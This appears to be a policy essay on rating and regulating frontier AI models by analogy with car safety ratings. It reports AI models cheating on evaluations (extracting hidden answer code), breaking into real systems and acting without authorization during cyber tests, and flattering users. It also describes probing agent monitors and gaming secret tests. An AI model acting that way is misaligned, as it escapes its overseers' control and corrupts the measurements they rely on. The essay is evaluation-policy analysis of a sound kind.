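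Incident totals would be even less useful for comparing companies. California plans to publish anonymized, combined figures each year, starting in 2027. If five developers had 10 incidents between them, the public wouldn't know whether each had two or one had all 10. The state has a reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it could name the company and the general type of incident without revealing those details.

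The European code could also help raters get access to models. It requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similarly safe to one already examined. Ordinary subscriptions don't include those versions. If several evaluators used the same test on every company's model and published the scores, those scores would be much closer to a crash rating than anything in the state laws.

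A legislature could go further by requiring every large developer to publish its results on the same few tests, without requiring any particular score. Similarly, carmakers must show NHTSA's star ratings on window stickers. Developers could no longer choose flattering tests, and the government wouldn't yet have to decide how safe a model must be. If the scores later turned out to predict harm, the government would already have the data to set a minimum.

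Public ratings would work best for hazards that a rater can describe openly, such as leaked data or bad medical advice. The state laws let developers redact information to protect public safety and national security, and developers could justify redacting a detailed score for help with biological weapons on those grounds. For such dangers, a rater might have to publish only a broad grade and show the evidence to officials.

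## Fitting either approach to proprietary models that change often

A car that IIHS buys and crashes in March has the same design as the cars customers drive in June. A proprietary frontier model runs on its developer's computers, so outsiders can only send it requests through the developer's service, and the developer can change it overnight for everyone.

### Three ways to reach a model

| Route | What a tester can use | What a tester can find | Who can refuse |
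|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | The released product, with its safeguards | How the product treats an ordinary user or a persistent attacker | The developer, by closing the account |
| Agreement | Whatever the contract allows, often before release | Abilities that safeguards hide, and sometimes weaknesses inside the company | The developer |
| Legal power | Whatever the statute allows | The same, including things the developer would rather not show | Nobody, without risking a penalty |

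Testing the public service is the closest equivalent to buying a car anonymously. A rater can open an ordinary account and publish the findings without anyone's approval. But safety testers send the kind of requests that developers watch for, so the developer may restrict the account. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that limits on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few answers for a reliable result. If a chatbot refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether the model is capable of answering it. By the time the tester finds a danger, the model is also already available to the public.

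Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of deeper access that developers can give testers. With black-box access, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs, although the developer may switch off filters or supply a version it never trained to refuse requests. With grey-box access, testers can also train the model on their own examples and see how likely it was to choose each word. With white-box access, they can inspect and alter the model's internal calculations, which can reveal dangerous abilities that questions alone would miss.

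Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 5,000 attempts. A tester with black-box access would need about 15,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate the 1-in-5,000 rate from a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of the words in that answer. Testers can also train the model on new examples. If a few examples undo its refusals and it then answers well, it already had the ability.

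In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about outside tests of their leading models. It found no such disclosures from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had given testers a version without refusal training, and Google DeepMind had switched off its filters, but these are all still forms of black-box access.

Testers also had little time. Under the European code, testers should get at least 20 business days with most models. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think testers with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. OpenAI's longest testing period for GPT-5 was two to three weeks. xAI reported the longest period, more than five weeks, but then got an F in the institute's next index, so a long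 testing period doesn't prove much about a company.

Access by agreement also lets the developer influence what the public hears. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got a version without guardrails and could read the model's raw reasoning. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, and METR warns readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

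In October 2026 Anthropic went further. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly if it disagrees with a redaction. SecureBio, a biosecurity group on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, still needs permission to publish.

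People with this kind of access can find things that questioning a chatbot would never reveal. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October had a similar result.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access in general as still dependent on the developer's discretion.

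A law can remove that discretion. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission can demand access to models from 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can use this power to check compliance or investigate a serious risk, but it has no duty to test every release or publish a score. A legislature that wanted a public rating would have to give a rater access and require publication.

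Developers have a fair argument against giving everyone deep access to their models. A tester with such access learns how to get around the safeguards, and attackers may find it easier to steal from the tester than from the developer. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Compelled access would therefore probably suit only a few well-protected institutes, and anyone else would have to use the public service.

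### Why raters hide their questions

An AI developer that knows the questions in a test can train its model to answer them well without changing the rest of its behavior, whereas a carmaker that knows every detail of a crash test still has to build a car that survives it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5 percent of dangerous requests, and its developer has seen 40 percent of the test prompts and fixed the answers to those. The model will then give harmful answers to 3 percent of the test prompts, but still to 5 percent of the dangerous requests it receives in use.

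Running a test can reveal its contents to the model's owner. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out that evaluators who test a model through its owner's service send their prompts as readable text. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they don't keep these prompts, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible, but a rater has to rely on these assurances.

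*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution that Google tried in August 2026. The model and the prompts are placed in a sealed area of a computer, where the hardware encrypts the data so that whoever runs the machine can't read it. The hardware also issues a signed record of the program running there, so each side can check that the program will do only what they agreed. This kept Google from reading the prompts and the testers from copying the model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute supplied secret prompts for the trial.

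This method is promising, but Google used one of its small models and ran the test in its own cloud, so the testers still had to trust Google for part of the protection. The method also doesn't prevent a model from recognizing a test by its wording.

Other tests must stay secret because their questions are dangerous, as a good set of questions about making a pathogen is. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat these tests to check the grade.

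Secrecy is an even bigger problem for a minimum standard. NHTSA lets a carmaker that fails a compliance test examine the car, the instruments and the data. An AI developer facing a ban would reasonably ask to see the questions its model had failed, and once it had seen them, the regulator couldn't use them again. The regulator could publish its method with a few sample questions, show the developer the ones its model failed, and replace those. It would then need a steady supply of new questions as hard as the old ones.

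### When a test causes the accident

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cyber tests. An outside company had set up the test environment and mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. A few days later, the AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test where its staff had deliberately given the model internet access.

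Anthropic first halted cyber tests that could reach the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a wider pause on all outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, on the company's own. By 31 August, Anthropic had let outside testers resume if they accepted new rules.

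Testers must now normally run the model in an environment without internet access and check before every evaluation that it is offline. They should first have the model try to escape the environment under close human supervision. They must also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that can't succeed honestly is more likely to look for another way. During the test, a monitor must watch the model and stop it if it goes beyond its instructions.

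One rule is that testers should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access. In the July incidents, testers had told the models there was no internet access, which may have encouraged the models to treat real systems as simulated.

These are sensible precautions, and Anthropic had good reason to stop. But for part of August, outsiders couldn't produce a cyber score for any unreleased Anthropic model. A voluntary rating system would have left those scores blank. If the law had required an outside cyber test before release, officials would have had to hold back new models or waive the test. Small university groups may also find it hard to meet the new rules, which would leave fewer independent testers.

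### What the grade describes

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable widely and gives Mythos to selected partners, some of whom need help with cyber defense that Fable's filters would block. One grade can't describe both products. The share of dangerous requests that a product answers depends on the model and the filter together:

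harmful answers = share the model would answer × share the filter misses

Suppose the model would answer 60 percent of dangerous cyber requests without a filter, and the filter catches 95 percent of those answers. The filtered product then gives harmful answers to 3 percent of the requests. If customers complain about unnecessary refusals and the developer loosens the filter so that it catches only 90 percent, that figure doubles to 6 percent, even though the model and its name haven't changed.

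Proprietary models do change after release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026. Matt (2026), in *Five Things*, a newsletter on biosecurity, recounts that the American government had Fable 5 switched off in June and that Anthropic redeployed it on 1 July under the same name. A customer couldn't tell from the name whether a grade from early June still applied.

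Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds before the user's first message, can change a product just as much. In July 2025 xAI altered the instructions for its chatbot Grok on the social network X, and Grok began praising Hitler. xAI blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model. Three months earlier, OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o, kept the name, and withdrawn the new version within days because it flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. The update had done well in OpenAI's own tests, which didn't measure flattery.

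New tools matter too, because a model that can search the web or run programs can do harm that the same model couldn't do in a plain chat window. With three filter settings, two system prompts and four sets of tools, a single model can come in 24 versions. Business customers also write their own system prompts, so no rater could test every version.

To measure misuse, raters should grade the least protected version that a stranger can buy. To measure harm to ordinary users, they should grade the version most people get when they open the app. Restricted products such as Mythos need their own entry, with a description of who can get access. Car raters similarly grade the headlights on a base model separately from those on an expensive one.

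### Release dates and rulemaking

Anthropic made five releases between 9 June and 28 September 2026, an average of one every 28 days. NHTSA took 40 months to turn its side-impact proposal into a final rule. At Anthropic's pace, a developer would release more than 40 further models in that time.

The comparison exaggerates the problem a little. The five releases belonged to different product lines, and each line changed more slowly. Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5. A rule also doesn't have to change whenever a product does. NHTSA's limit on the head injury score outlasted many generations of cars, because the force a human skull can withstand hasn't changed since 1970.

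The pace is a more immediate problem for testers. An evaluator who took the European code's full twenty business days, or four weeks, for each Anthropic release would finish one just as the next arrived. Written reviews take even longer. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier. METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November. By then, more than three months had passed since the events in the report, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

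A slow review can still be valuable if it examines things that change slowly, such as how a company monitors its models or who can stop a release, but it is much less valuable if it scores a particular model.

### Tests that wear out

A numerical rule can go out of date because models become too good for the test. METR's measure of time horizon shows how fast this can happen. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours. A regulator could have used that estimate despite the wide range.

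Seven months later, METR considered none of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the answer. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks, the ones it needed most, and the plausible range for the estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours.

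If a regulator had proposed a limit based on this test in November 2025 and taken as long to finalize it as NHTSA took with its side-impact rule, the limit would have become final in March 2029, but the test was no longer reliable by June 2026.

Anthropic's clearest tests of how far AI speeds up its own research have also reached their maximum scores and no longer register improvement, according to The Next Web. Anthropic has changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons from a model that could "significantly help" an attacker to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. It says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a rating that used Anthropic's thresholds would have improved without any change in the models.

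Tests of safeguards may stay useful longer than tests of ability, because a tester can measure how many hours or dollars it takes to get a dangerous answer, as FAR.AI does, and that figure has no maximum. But these tests get more expensive as safeguards improve. If a successful attack takes a skilled team six months, the rater has to pay a skilled team for six months to establish that.

### Keeping a grade current

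European rules on car software first address how to tell that the software has changed. United Nations Regulation No. 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, lets makers give the software behind an approved function an identification number that an inspector can read from the car. Before sending out an update, the maker must determine whether it affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, go back to the authority. The authority also certifies the maker's process for managing updates, for at most three years at a time.

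Carmakers in the United States don't need permission to issue updates, but they have to recall any that turn out to be unsafe. Tesla sent some owners driver-assistance software that let their cars roll slowly through stop signs. In 2022, after NHTSA objected, the company recalled nearly 54,000 cars and removed the feature with another update. American raters have also had to deal with unannounced versions. When Tesla stopped fitting radar to some models in 2021, IIHS withdrew its safety award until it had tested the new version, even though the models' names hadn't changed.

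AI developers could easily adopt a similar identification number. Each product would have a public version code that changed whenever the developer altered the model, filters, system prompt or tools, and each grade would apply to only one code. This would cost almost nothing. The code wouldn't show whether a change mattered, though, and a developer that adjusted its filters every day would produce hundreds of codes a year. The European system has a similar gap, because the carmaker makes the first judgment about whether an update affects safety.

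A regulator or rater could list the changes that require a new test. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends retesting safeguards when a developer changes the training data or the safeguards, trains the model further, adds a tool, or builds the model into a larger system. The AI Security Institute would also include changes that the developer didn't make, such as a new way around safeguards, because these can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

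The time needed for testing depends on how thorough the test is. The institute estimated that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and that its most thorough tests take several weeks. A developer that discovers a hole in its filters should close it the same day, so the rules would have to let developers make urgent repairs first and test afterwards.

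Small changes can also add up. Suppose a new test is required when an update lowers a filter's success rate by 2 percentage points or more. A developer could make four updates that each lower it by 1.5 points, taking it from 95 to 89 percent, and never trigger a test. The filter would then miss more than twice as many dangerous answers as before. Comparing each update with the last tested version, instead of with the previous update, would fix this.

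**Comparison with a tested model.** The European code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already complied. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases a large model and two smaller ones together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and protects the smaller ones in the same way, they require little extra work. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison depends on benchmark results and on features such as the models' architecture. A developer usually has that information only about its own models.

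METR used similar reasoning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain severe risks, and it judged the new model to be a modest improvement, with no important changes in its design, its training incentives or what it could do in the world.

This exemption saves a great deal of work and is reasonable for a smaller or slightly improved model. It fails when the benchmarks become too easy to tell models apart. If two models both score 98 percent, they look equally dangerous even if one is far more capable. The exemption also depends on the quality of the first model's evaluation, so a danger that the testers missed could go undetected in every model that relies on it.

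**Expiry dates.** Australia and New Zealand's car-rating program retires its ratings after six years. Old ratings can mislead. Euro NCAP gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when the car was much the same but the tests were harder. The Renault Zoe fell from five stars in 2013 to none in 2021, partly because Renault had replaced a side air bag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest.

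An AI grade would need a much shorter life, perhaps 90 days. An expiry date works even if the developer doesn't disclose a change, and it forces the rater to test with up-to-date attacks. But the rater has to retest products that haven't changed, and if the rater falls behind, good products may lose their grades. If changes come at random times, each also goes untested for 45 days on average, longer than the average gap between Anthropic's releases.

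**Continuous testing.** A rater could instead send prompts to the public service every day and watch for a change in its answers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2 to 3 percent, it would need about 3,800 prompts before the change and as many after. If it used fresh prompts each time, it would go through a secret set the size of AILuminate's in just over three days. If it reused prompts, the developer would have many chances to learn them. At the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate, a daily test would also wrongly report a change about 18 times a year, so the rater would need to confirm each alarm before publishing anything.

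Continuous testing would catch a sudden problem like Grok's within a day, provided the test covered it. It would miss a dangerous ability that the filters hid, or a risk from a model the company uses only internally. Somebody has to be inside the company to find those. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a proposal from AVERI, an auditing group founded by former OpenAI employees. The proposal's highest level involves years of auditing with access to all internal information. That would be expensive, and few people are qualified to do it.

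**Plans agreed in advance.** The US Food and Drug Administration has a method designed for software that keeps changing. Since 2022, Congress has explicitly allowed it to approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result is good enough, and how the changes could affect patients. After approval, the maker can make any change that fits the plan without a new application.

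Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as the new version still finds at least 92 percent of the cases in a fixed test set and raises false alarms in no more than 10 percent of healthy patients. The regulator does most of its work once, and the company can improve the product without waiting. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a related practice in aviation, where the software standard requires documentation throughout a program's life, which lets authorities audit what the maker did.

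A frontier developer could agree on a similar plan with the regulator for its filters. It might be free to adjust them as long as they still stopped 97 percent of a secret set of attacks, but need approval before adding a tool that could act on other people's computers. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge the plan and a way to check that the developer kept to it. Attacks outside the secret set could still get past the filters.

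The method works less well for a new model. The X-ray software has one intended use, so the company can predict most of what might go wrong when retraining it. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer often doesn't know what the next version will be able to do until after training it. A plan could cover filters, prompts and minor updates, but a newly trained model would need its own full evaluation.
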